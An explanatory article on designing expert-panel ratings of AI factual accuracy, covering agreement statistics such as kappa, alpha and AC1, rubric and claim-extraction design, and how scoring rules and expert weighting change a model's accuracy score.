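# Designing expert-panel ratings of AI factual accuracy that are reliable and reproducible

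## What a panel judges and how its agreement is measured

In AI evaluation, an expert panel is a group of specialists who judge whether what a model has written is true. Doctors rate medical answers, lawyers rate legal ones, and historians, journalists and scientists rate answers in their own fields. The organisers then summarise the judgments as a figure, such as the share of a model's statements that the panel accepted. How much to trust that figure depends partly on how closely the specialists agreed. Statisticians have argued about how to measure agreement since at least the 1950s.

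A model might answer a question about the diabetes drug metformin in four sentences: "Metformin is the first-choice drug for type 2 diabetes. It works mainly by cutting the amount of sugar that the liver releases. It does not usually cause weight gain. People with kidney disease should not take it." Each sentence is a claim, meaning a statement in the answer that an expert can check on its own. An expert's judgment of a claim, or of a whole answer, is a verdict.

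Two diabetes specialists review the answer. Both mark the sentences about the liver and about weight as supported. Dr A accepts that metformin is the first choice, since doctors have long started treatment with it. Dr B rejects this because current guidelines favour other drugs for many patients who also have heart or kidney disease. Dr A accepts the last sentence as a safe simplification for a lay reader, but Dr B marks it as an error because only patients with severe kidney disease must avoid the drug. Dr A therefore marks all four claims as supported, and Dr B marks two. If asked for one verdict on the whole answer, Dr A would probably write "accurate" and Dr B "inaccurate".

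The two doctors disagree about how much qualification a true statement needs, and nobody had told them what to require. Neither made a mistake or lacks knowledge. A rubric (the written rules, categories and examples that experts use to reach a verdict) might have settled the question in advance.

### Judging without an answer key

Expert panels are used to judge factual accuracy when there is no answer key that a program could check answers against, as there is for a multiple-choice exam. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, took 958 claims from paragraphs that two models had written about scientific concepts. Two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the field first decided whether each claim could be checked scientifically, and then whether a set of reference documents supported it. In contested history, even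 the references can be disputed. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, paired a mainstream account of each of 500 events with a documented revisionist one, and treated neither as definitive truth.

Without an answer key, the organisers cannot mark the experts' verdicts right or wrong, but they can observe whether the experts agree. Agreement is not a substitute for everything else they want to know. Reliability, validity and reproducibility need to be kept separate, because a panel can lack any one of them and still have the other two. Reliability is how consistent the verdicts are, whether or not they are right. Validity is how closely the verdicts match the truth that the panel set out to measure. Reproducibility is how close a second panel, following the same written procedure, comes to the first panel's result.

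Suppose fifteen experts each misjudge 30% of true-or-false claims, randomly and independently. Any two of them will agree on only 58% of claims, which is poor reliability, but the majority verdict will be right on about 95%. A second panel of fifteen such experts will reach the same majority verdict as the first on about 90% of claims.

Ratings can be reliable without being valid when all the raters share a mistake. If all the doctors in a country learned the same outdated dosage, a panel of them will agree, and a second panel will agree with the first, but both will be wrong. Language models used as raters can also be consistently wrong. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) had models guess from a question how expert the asker was, and ran each question five times. DeepSeek V4-Pro's answers across runs scored about 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but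 they were right only 20 to 22% of the time, roughly what random guessing among the five levels of expertise would give.

Panelists can agree with one another and still produce ratings that another panel can't reproduce, if they rely on a shared convention that isn't in the rubric. For example, three economists from one institute might all accept figures rounded to the nearest ten per cent, which is accurate enough for the study's purpose. If another team gave the same rubric to three economists elsewhere, and they marked every rounded figure as an error, the accuracy score would be much lower.

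The statistics that follow measure only reliability, usually as inter-rater agreement, or how far different experts give the same verdict on the same item. The formulas also work for intra-rater agreement, or how far one expert gives the same verdict when shown the item again. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement* that agreement does not by itself prove that the judgments are valid, though it can expose unclear guidelines and systematic differences between raters.

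### Observed agreement and expected agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can mislead, because experts can often agree by chance. If two experts each mark 90% of claims as true, and their verdicts are statistically independent, they will both say "true" on 81% of claims (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "false" on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Vach and Gerke (2023) give this calculation in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* and add that 80% is the lowest possible agreement rate at this prevalence. Prevalence is the share of items in one category, here true claims. In practice, researchers estimate it from the experts' own verdicts, since those are all they have.

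Chance-corrected coefficients try to strip out the lucky part. Most of them have one form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement above the baseline, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above it. A perfect panel scores 1, and a panel that only matches the baseline scores 0. The baseline is the agreement expected by chance, which nobody observes directly. Menzner and Leidner stress that it follows from a model of how experts would have assigned verdicts if the agreement of interest were absent. The coefficients differ because their inventors chose different models.

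Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, calculates the agreement expected by chance from each expert's own share of true and false verdicts. If one expert marks 90% of claims true and the other 80%, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 plus 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the average of the two experts' shares for both.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which amounts to the same general form. It uses the pooled baseline, with a small correction for the number of items. Alpha is appealing for its flexibility. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that it can handle any number of raters, missing verdicts, and scales from plain categories to ordered scores, where small disagreements can count less than large ones. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) equates alpha with Cohen's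 kappa when two experts rate every item. This is a mistake, because the pooled baseline makes alpha nearly equal to Scott's pi, which differs from Cohen's kappa when one expert is harsher than the other.

Randolph's kappa calculates expected agreement without using the experts' verdicts. It is based on the assumption that a guessing expert picks every category equally often, so expected agreement is 1 divided by the number of categories, or 0.5 for true and false. The coefficient is also called the G-index, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and, for two categories, PABAK. Adding a third category such as "cannot tell" to a rubric lowers expected agreement to 0.33, so 88% agreement scores 0.82 instead of 0.76 even if nobody uses the new category. In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Kilem Gwet, the statistician behind AC1, rejects this objection on the ground that adding categories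 to raise the score is malpractice, not a fault of the statistic. However, the score also rises when a team adds a category for good reasons.

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, assumes that experts are certain about some items and guess at random between true and false on the others. Chance agreement can occur only on the guessed items, where it happens half the time. No one can tell which items were guessed, so Gwet estimates their share from the balance of the verdicts, treating a more even split between true and false as a sign of more guessing. If p is the average share of claims marked true, the expected chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p).

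The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits panels that give scores, such as accuracy from 1 to 10. It is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between experts or noise. It has no explicit "expected" term, but it belongs to the same family. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) notes that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi can both be read as intraclass correlations. James sets out six versions of the ICC, which differ in whether the experts represent a larger population of experts and whether the number describes one expert's score or the average of several.

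### One set of verdicts, four answers

Two experts judge the same 100 claims. They agree that 84 are true and 4 are false. They disagree on the other 12, with each expert rating 6 of them true and 6 false.

Observed agreement is 84 plus 4 out of 100, or 0.88. Each expert has marked 90 claims true and 10 false.

For Cohen's kappa, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The coefficient is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33.

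For Randolph's kappa, expected agreement is 0.5, and the coefficient is 0.38 / 0.5 = 0.76.

For AC1, expected agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the coefficient is 0.70 / 0.82 = 0.85.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same chance-agreement baseline as Cohen's kappa in this case, 0.82, and its small-sample correction raises the result slightly to 0.34. Scoring true as 1 and false as 0 gives an intraclass correlation of 0.33 or 0.34 for a single expert, depending on the version, and about 0.50 for the average of the two experts' scores.

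The same hundred pairs of verdicts can correctly yield either 0.33 or 0.85. The gap comes from prevalence, as two variations on the example show. In the first, agreement stays at 88%, but the experts mark half the claims true and half false. In the second, each expert again marks 90 claims true and ten false, but they never mark the same claim false.

| Statistic | 88% agreement, 90% marked true | 88% agreement, 50% marked true | 80% agreement, 90% marked true, no shared "false" |
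|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.11 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When true and false claims are equally common, all four statistics have the same value. As the share of true claims rises above half, kappa and alpha fall, AC1 rises and Randolph's kappa stays the same, even if the experts agree just as often. Good models make mostly true claims, so panels that rate them will usually face this imbalance, and the same experts can have a lower kappa when they rate a better model. If both experts mark all 100 claims true, expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero. For this reason, *Whose Safety?* (2026), where one set of labels was uniform by design, reports only percent agreement and AC1 for that set and adds kappa elsewhere.

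### The quarrel over kappa and AC1

Many researchers regard the fall in kappa as a defect, known since 1990 as the kappa paradox. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, studied pairs of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013). For some disorders, two of the pairs agreed on 88 to 90% of patients, yet kappa was 0, while AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. They concluded that AC1 is superior. Zec, Soriani and colleagues also chose AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), after three evaluators had judged the quality of 57 clinical trials.

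The zeros look more reasonable alongside the raw counts. One of those pairs saw eight patients. Both clinicians ruled out avoidant personality disorder in seven and they split on the eighth, so a kappa of 0 is a harsh summary of their agreement. But 0.86 is a generous one, because they never both diagnosed the disorder in the same patient, and the data therefore contain no evidence that they would recognise the same case.

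Vach and Gerke criticize AC1 more strongly. They note that 2 × p × (1 − p) is the rate at which two independent experts with the same habits would be expected to disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they call counterintuitive, and so it rises as the verdicts grow more lopsided. In their example, shown in the last column of the table, agreement is as low as it can be, yet AC1 is still 0.76. Gwet replies in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that Cohen's baseline is a true probability of agreement only if the experts judge independently. Competent experts looking at the same claim do not, Gwet argues, so kappa subtracts a quantity that may not describe anything that happened.

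Both criticisms are valid, and how to weigh them for a panel on factual accuracy depends on what the panel is for. Menzner and Leidner contrast two cases. Aircraft engineers checking a part against a list of possible defects leave nearly every box empty, and their agreement that the part is sound is informative. But if raters disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, adding a long list of irrelevant animals makes them agree on almost every item without agreeing on anything of interest. If the panel's job is to certify that a model's claims are true, the 84 shared "true" verdicts in the worked example matter a lot. If its job is to find errors, it is more useful to know that when one expert marked a claim false, the other agreed only 4 times out of 10. AC1 obscures this low rate, and kappa gives only a rough indication of it.

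Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main statistic before seeing the data, and reporting it along with raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. This takes little effort, and without it readers cannot compare coefficients from different studies. In Abu Ahmad and colleagues' data, 72% agreement on factuality corresponded to a kappa of 0.30 overall, while 73% agreement in the arts and humanities corresponded to a kappa of 0.06. Ortu and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.656 among three AI judges, along with 77.7% agreement and 77.6% prevalence, which together imply a pooled kappa of about 0.36. If one paper reported only that AC1 and another only that kappa, readers would wrongly conclude that the first paper's raters were far more consistent.

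### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually treat an alpha above 0.667 as good enough for tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 as good enough for firm ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies these limits to a group of AI judges.

Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.8 threshold to a comment Klaus Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by human readers. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. His comment was about one use of data in one field, and about reliability measured with alpha. Carletta applied it to kappa in 1996, assuming the two statistics were similar enough in practice. None of this work tested whether 0.8 is a suitable threshold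 for publishing a panel's verdicts on a model's claims.

Many papers describe kappa using the verbal bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still recommended them as a guide. Wongpakaran and colleagues print three scales side by side, on which a kappa of 0.76 is "substantial" (Landis and Koch), "good" (Altman) or "excellent" (Fleiss). Using the Landis and Koch bands for AC1 is worse, because they were written for kappa and AC1 tends to be higher. In the worked example, switching from kappa to AC1 would change the label from "fair" to "almost perfect" even though the verdicts stayed the same. Vach and Gerke say researchers should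 stop applying the bands to AC1, and a review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also calls this inappropriate.

*krippendorffsalpha* (2021), the guide to a software package for computing alpha, notes that even Krippendorff, and Landis and Koch, allow that the right threshold for agreement may depend on context. More flexible statistics do not make the threshold easier to choose. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject, favours weighted coefficients like alpha for many tasks but warns that their values are even harder to interpret.

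There is also reason to doubt that any single threshold could work. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, trained a classifier on the corrupted labels, and tested it against both sets. When the simulated coders erred at random, the classifier performed better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappa. When the coders overused one label, the classifier learned to do the same, so testing it against the corrupted labels overstated its performance. This could happen even with kappa above 0.8 if the pattern the classifier had to learn was weak. The study concerned machine learning, but the distinction between random and systematic error also applies to panels, because averaging over more claims reduces random error but not errors that are shared or one-sided.

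The coefficients reveal little about whether one expert is more severe, meaning more inclined in general to mark claims as wrong. Suppose the worked example keeps its 84 and 4 agreed claims, but the second expert is the one who says "false" on all 12 split claims. The second expert is now plainly more severe, yet percent agreement, alpha, Randolph's kappa and AC1 do not change. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.36, because two experts with different habits would agree less often by chance. Only the four raw counts distinguish a pair of experts who each make occasional slips from a pair who apply different standards, and those counts take one line to publish.

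## The case for a strict rubric applied to single claims

When two experts mark claims by different standards, the simplest remedy is to write down one standard for both. On this view, vague instructions cause most of the disagreement on a panel. Specialists given the same claim and evidence usually agree on the facts and disagree only where the organisers left them to decide what "accurate" requires. Dr A and Dr B disagreed over metformin for this reason.

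*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers to patients' questions about pancreatic cancer, originally included a scoring criterion stating that high-dose vitamin C "has not been proven to improve outcomes". Two AI graders applied it to the same answer. One gave 0 points out of 10 because the answer never mentioned that the evidence was inconclusive. The other gave 10 because the answer did not support the treatment. The criterion stated a fact but didn't specify what an answer had to do to earn the points. The revised version requires the answer to say explicitly that the benefit is unproven, which makes the criterion much less ambiguous.

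### Why single claims

Researchers had split texts into small units for years, but the method became standard for language models with *FActScore*. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for biographies of 183 people and divided each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Freelancers then checked every fact against English Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports.

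Min and colleagues thought a sentence was too large a unit to rate, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They argued that a "partly supported" label would be subjective and could lower agreement. Failing any text that contains an error would be too blunt, since a biography with 67% of its facts supported would get the same zero as one with 10%. When two freelancers checked the same facts, they agreed on 88 to 96% of them, depending on the model. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, and checking biographies against a single encyclopedia is about as easy a task as a panel will face.

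In 2024 Wei, Yang and colleagues built on FActScore with a system called SAFE. SAFE adds instructions to the step that splits text into claims, then rewrites each claim separately so that it makes sense on its own (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*).

Another reason to avoid verdicts on whole answers is that each expert must somehow combine the good and bad parts, and the rubric may not control how. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Under the official rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five language models labelled every sentence, and the paper compared the human labels with the lowest sentence label, which follows the official rule, and with the average. The average matched the human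 labels better for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

They also looked at summaries that people had passed even though all five models had flagged a sentence. An annotator rechecked 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. The evidence is indirect, because the models mislabelled between 10 and 29% of sentences in a manual check. But it suggests how raters could agree about every sentence in an answer and still disagree about the whole answer, if some average across sentences and others fail the answer for a single error.

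### From an answer to a list of claims

The first step is to extract the claims. Metropolitansky and Larson require that every claim follow from the answer, that the list include everything in the answer that someone could check, and that each claim keep its meaning outside its original context. They do not aim for the smallest possible claims, because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into two claims, one for each state, but further splitting could produce "California exists".

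Next, the organisers filter the list. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about politics and current events, keeps a claim only if it stands alone, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and is faithful to the answer. In the metformin example, "It does not usually cause weight gain" does not stand alone until someone replaces "It" with the drug's name.

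A claim can look complete on its own and still lack the context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. They therefore propose checking the claim with and without the missing context, and treating the omission as a fault only if the verdict changes.

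Unfiltered lists of claims can include items that experts cannot rate properly. Zhao and colleagues print the 48 claims that a model extracted from one GPT-5 answer. One item names more than ten genetic markers that doctors should test for, so an expert who objects to a single marker must either fail the whole item or ignore the objection. Another is that the author is available to help sort through options, which medical evidence could not confirm or refute.

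Language models now do most of the splitting of answers into claims, and they do it fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that did not make sense alone. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of AI answers for veterinarians, found mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 passages. However, people do not always agree on what makes a good claim. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), annotators judged extracted claims on five qualities, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.5 to 0.88. Filtering claims therefore moves some of the disagreement to an earlier stage, but it is still worthwhile because the organisers can settle the list once and give every expert the same one.

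Some sentences have no single meaning to extract. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction tool, drops a sentence if readers would probably disagree on how to interpret it. This improves agreement among raters partly by removing the hardest sentences, and it means a model can avoid being rated by writing vaguely. A panel that uses this rule should publish how many sentences it dropped.

### Fixing the evidence and the verdicts

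A model's correct claim about who leads a government can become false by the time an expert reads it a month later. Wilde and colleagues therefore give raters the date of each answer so they can judge it by what was known then.

Experts can also disagree because they used different evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021) is a collection of claims that paid annotators checked against Wikipedia. It reports verdict agreement of 0.92 when two annotators chose identical evidence, and concludes that most disagreement came from the choice of evidence. The 0.92 figure probably overstates the benefit of fixing the evidence, since claims for which two people find the same evidence are likely to be easier anyway.

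Giving all raters the same documents also changes the question from whether a claim is true to whether those documents support it. Min and colleagues explicitly define accuracy relative to a source that readers trust, so faults in the source count against the model. Of 30 sampled facts that raters had rejected, one was rejected because of an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

The rubric must then define every verdict, including the one for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. *VERISCORE* (2024) classifies claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Three annotators chose the same category for 82% of 50 claims, with a kappa of 0.73. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives raters a separate label for conflicting evidence but later merges it into "inconclusive". Zhao and colleagues instead accept an answer that gives either estimate when two studies conflict, such as one that puts the rate of depression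 among people with pancreatic cancer as high as 75% and another that puts it at 30 to 50%. Any of these policies can work if all raters follow the same one.

Setting the strictness is probably the most neglected step. A rubric could define "most" as more than half of a named group and require a source that counts the group's members. It could allow rounding within 5%. For medical answers to lay readers, it could allow any simplification that would not lead a patient to a worse decision. Dr B might then have to accept the sentence about kidney disease. For answers to doctors, a rubric could require the exception to be stated. Either rule could get the two doctors to agree, so the choice should depend on who will read the answers.

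A rubric that names a category also needs to define its threshold. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used GPT-5.2 as an AI judge, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a person. The judge rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, which the paper attributes to the judge's stricter use of the category "overstated" on borderline claims.

Practice rounds expose such gaps before they affect the final ratings. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide whether sentences contained a factual claim. Alpha rose from 0.44 to 0.72 after two practice rounds in which the annotators discussed their disagreements. Some of that gain may come from habits the three picked up from one another and never wrote down, which would not help a second panel. So after the last practice round, the organisers should freeze the rubric and measure agreement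 on new items, preferably with experts who did not help write the rubric.

### Six physicians and 300 answers

Those steps are plausible, but few experiments have had experts judge the same material both as whole answers and in smaller pieces. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment with six physicians. It used 100 questions from users of a health app, each paired with three answers: one from doctors, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each of the 300 answers. In one design they rated the answer as a whole, and in the other they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. In both designs they used a detailed codebook to score correctness, relevance to the question, and whether the answer communicated risks.

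The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa, after Bologna and colleagues had reduced a five-point scale to three points.

| What the physicians rated | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance. This makes sense because an expert can often check a sentence about a drug by itself, but a sentence that looks like a digression may be a necessary part of a relevant answer. Risks are even harder to rate, because the expert has to notice what is missing. The gain in the row for risks also shrinks to 0.27 if a single sentence about risk is enough for the answer to pass.

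Rating sentence by sentence took 459.8 seconds per answer, compared with 239.3 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six sentences.

The design also changed which answers scored highest. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' scored 0.78 for correctness, well below GPT-4's (0.92) and Llama's (0.93). Rated sentence by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, the highest of the three. They were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and polish for accuracy. They may be right, but raters may also have reasonably marked short answers down for leaving out something important, which sentence-level ratings don't measure.

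The rise in Randolph's kappa from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for single sentences is weaker evidence than it looks, because this kappa doesn't adjust for how common each rating is, and the physicians rated nearly every sentence correct. On a three-point scale, a kappa of 0.90 means that the physicians agreed on about 93% of sentences. The sentence-level scores were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for physicians. If these are the shares of sentences rated correct, raters who assigned "correct" at random at those rates would agree about 94% of the time, which also gives a kappa of about 0.90. The same calculation for whole answers gives a kappa of 0.69, slightly below the physicians' 0.74.

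This estimate is rough. If a "neutral" rating earned half a point, more of the agreement would be real in both designs. Bologna and colleagues released their ratings, so another team could settle this by counting how often two physicians objected to the same sentence. Until someone does, the study provides good evidence that splitting an answer changes its score, but poor evidence that it helps experts recognise the same errors.

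The physicians also rated six answers twice to check their consistency. On correctness, they gave the same rating 97.2% of the time for whole answers and 86.4% of the time for sentences. Rating sentences also made them less consistent on relevance, but they were more consistent on risks (66.7%, against 47.2% for whole answers). Six answers are too few to establish whether sentence-level rating makes experts more or less consistent.

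### NewsBench and the word "most"

NewsBench followed most of the recommended steps, with more senior experts than such projects usually have. Its first tier of senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders sets the standards in long interviews and decides difficult cases. A second tier of specialists tests the guidelines, helps revise them, and then rates the answers independently. Second-tier specialists with fact-checking experience led the writing of the standard for factual claims.

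Revising the guidelines worked well for one task, in which experts sorted the sources that a model cited into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial. Alpha rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 under the revised ones. On held-out sources, experts who had not helped develop the guidelines reached 0.83. This is the best evidence here for the strict-rubric view, because those experts had only the written rules to go by.

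Experts agreed much less on whether claims were true. Alpha was 0.47 on the claims that the team used for calibration and 0.39 on about 300 held-out claims. The drop could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, but both values are low. Wilde and colleagues had raised the share of false claims in the held-out set to 20%. If experts also marked about 20% of claims false, an alpha of 0.39 means that two experts agreed on about 80% of claims, but when one marked a claim false, the other did so only about half the time.

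Wilde and colleagues examined the experts' recorded reasons to see why they disagreed. They concluded that most disagreements were over how strictly to apply the standard, and few were over the facts. Their example is the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could know the same speeches and votes and still disagree about whether these are enough to justify saying "most states".

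If this diagnosis is correct, it favours a stricter rubric, because a panel can agree in advance on what "most" requires. Such rules seem to have helped elsewhere in NewsBench. Experts judging whether answers were politically neutral followed a flowchart with named rules and examples, and reached an alpha of 0.72 on held-out answers, even though neutrality sounds more subjective than the truth of a claim. The comparison is loose, since the two tasks differ in more than their instructions.

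Wilde and colleagues did not test the diagnosis, though. They had senior experts settle the disputed claims and give further guidance, but they report no second round in which new experts used a stricter rule. The example suggests that one rule would not be enough. A rule could define "most" of the UN's 193 members as at least 97, but experts would still have to decide whether calling for more seats amounts to saying that the Council lacks legitimacy, how serious a "serious" deficit is, and whether an abstention counts as speaking openly. A rubric can define some of these terms in advance, but no one can anticipate every vague phrase a model will produce.

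The *PanCanBench* criteria show the same limit. Zhao and colleagues wrote each criterion as a complete sentence, scored all or nothing, and meant it to be clear enough for a premedical student. When two cancer specialists in training applied 424 of the criteria, their agreement still reached a kappa of only 0.518.

### When ambiguous claims count as true

NewsBench experts mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it. They count every other claim as true, including claims that are ambiguous or that informed people dispute. This rule keeps the panel from recording errors it cannot prove. It also gives experts a default, which ought to help them agree.

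Counting inconclusive claims as correct, as the NewsBench rule does, can greatly raise a model's score. The *VERISCORE* annotators found 55% of claims supported and about 42% inconclusive, which leaves about 3% contradicted. Those claims would score 97% under the NewsBench rule, 55% if only supported claims counted, as in FActScore, and 95% if the panel excluded the inconclusive ones. The gap would be smaller for experts who could search freely, since these annotators worked from a given set of search results. Still, the choice of rule could affect scores more than any difference between two good models.

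The NewsBench rule also creates bad incentives, because a model would lose no points for inventing details too obscure for anyone to check or for using vague wording. "Share of claims the panel did not find false" would be a more accurate name for the result than "accuracy". A better design would have experts record "supported", "contradicted" and "cannot tell" separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

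### True or false, shades of support, and harm

A yes-or-no verdict requires experts to make fewer distinctions. Bologna and colleagues reduced their five-point scale to three points because the finer distinctions added variation but nothing useful. Min and colleagues objected to "partly supported" for similar reasons.

A middle category can work if the task is narrow. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators decided whether a quotation fully supported a clinical claim, partly supported it or did neither. They agreed on 64 of 70 quotation-claim pairs, with a kappa of 0.85. They had one short passage to consult for each claim, which is a much easier job than searching the whole medical literature. The organisers had also chosen the pairs so that full and partial support were about equally common.

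Agreement statistics that give partial credit for near misses can hide disagreement on longer scales. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI summaries of legal rulings from 1 to 5 on several qualities. On one quality, they gave the same score only 64.3% of the time, and their averages were 4.75 and 4.32, so one was harsher. Yet AC2, a relative of AC1 that gives partial credit, was 0.93. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so the two annotators could hardly be far apart.

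True-or-false verdicts also have the weakness that a wrong publication year counts as much as a wrong dose. Kartáč and colleagues therefore had veterinary professionals, students and recent graduates make two judgments about each of 4,068 claims. The raters first decided whether the cited excerpts supported the claim. In a separate task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much harm could follow if the claim was wrong and a vet acted on it. Alpha was 0.623 for support and 0.467 for harm. A statistical model of the harm ratings suggested that the raters were fairly consistent but used the scale differently, with some giving high scores more readily.

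The two judgments then combine into one score:

score = 1 − (sum of *w*^2.426 over unsupported claims) / (sum of *w*^2.426 over all claims)

Here *w* is the harm rating. Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. In their tests, varying the exponent between 1 and 3 made little difference to how well AI judges matched the experts. Asking about support and harm separately is a sensible compromise, because disagreement about harm does not change the true-or-false verdicts.

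### One false claim in seventeen

Suppose an answer contains 17 claims and the whole panel agrees that one is false. The score still depends on how the organisers count. In the harm-weighted row below, each of the 16 true claims has a harm rating of 2.

| Scoring rule | The false claim is trivial (harm 1) | The false claim is dangerous (harm 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 94% | 94% |
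| Answer must contain no false claim | Fail | Fail |
| Harm-weighted score | 99% | 63% |

In NewsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 made about 17 claims per answer, and 4.3% of its claims were false, but 41.1% of its answers contained at least one false claim. Models can rank differently depending on whether false claims or answers containing them are counted. Grok 4.3 had a lower rate of false claims than Claude, at 3.6%, but it made 19 claims per answer, and 42.9% of its answers contained a false claim.

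Scoring whole answers suits a reader who needs every statement to be right, but it magnifies the panel's mistakes. If experts wrongly reject 1% of true claims, an answer whose 17 claims are all true has a 16% chance of failing. A slightly stricter panel could therefore make a model look much worse, particularly if the model writes long answers. The three-sentence shortcut also works poorly with this kind of scoring, because if one sentence in a six-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

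Scoring by claim is less affected by stray verdicts, but the score depends on how finely the organisers split the text. If only California had banned plastic bags, the sentence about the two states would score 0% as one claim and 50% as two. Counting "California exists" as a third claim would raise the score to 67%, although the model's answer had not changed.

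## The case for weighting experts by how well they judge

Some experts will apply even a detailed rubric better than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has studied expert judgment since the 1980s, and several colleagues argue that organisers should test each expert with seed questions, whose answers only the organisers know, and give those who do well more say in the panel's conclusions. This is called performance weighting. The usual alternative, equal weighting, gives every expert the same say.

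The idea of weighting experts by how well they judge comes from structured expert elicitation, a set of formal procedures for collecting and combining expert judgments where data are missing. People have mostly used it to estimate quantities, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise sea level, so it needs some adaptation for judging AI claims.

### Experts differ, and status is a poor guide

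Weighting experts is worthwhile only if some judge noticeably better than others. Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports on 530 experts who took part in 49 studies between 2006 and 2019. Only 140 stated probabilities that fitted the facts well enough to pass a significance test at the 5% level. Most of the studies had at least one expert who passed, so panels usually included a good judge, but organisers needed a way to identify that person.

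Reputation does not seem to help much in identifying good judges. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions, and they largely agreed. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where people had heard only a one-minute introduction from each colleague. But the correlation between peer ratings and the size of people's errors on their first answers ranged from −0.39 to 0.22, and it was not statistically significant in any workshop.

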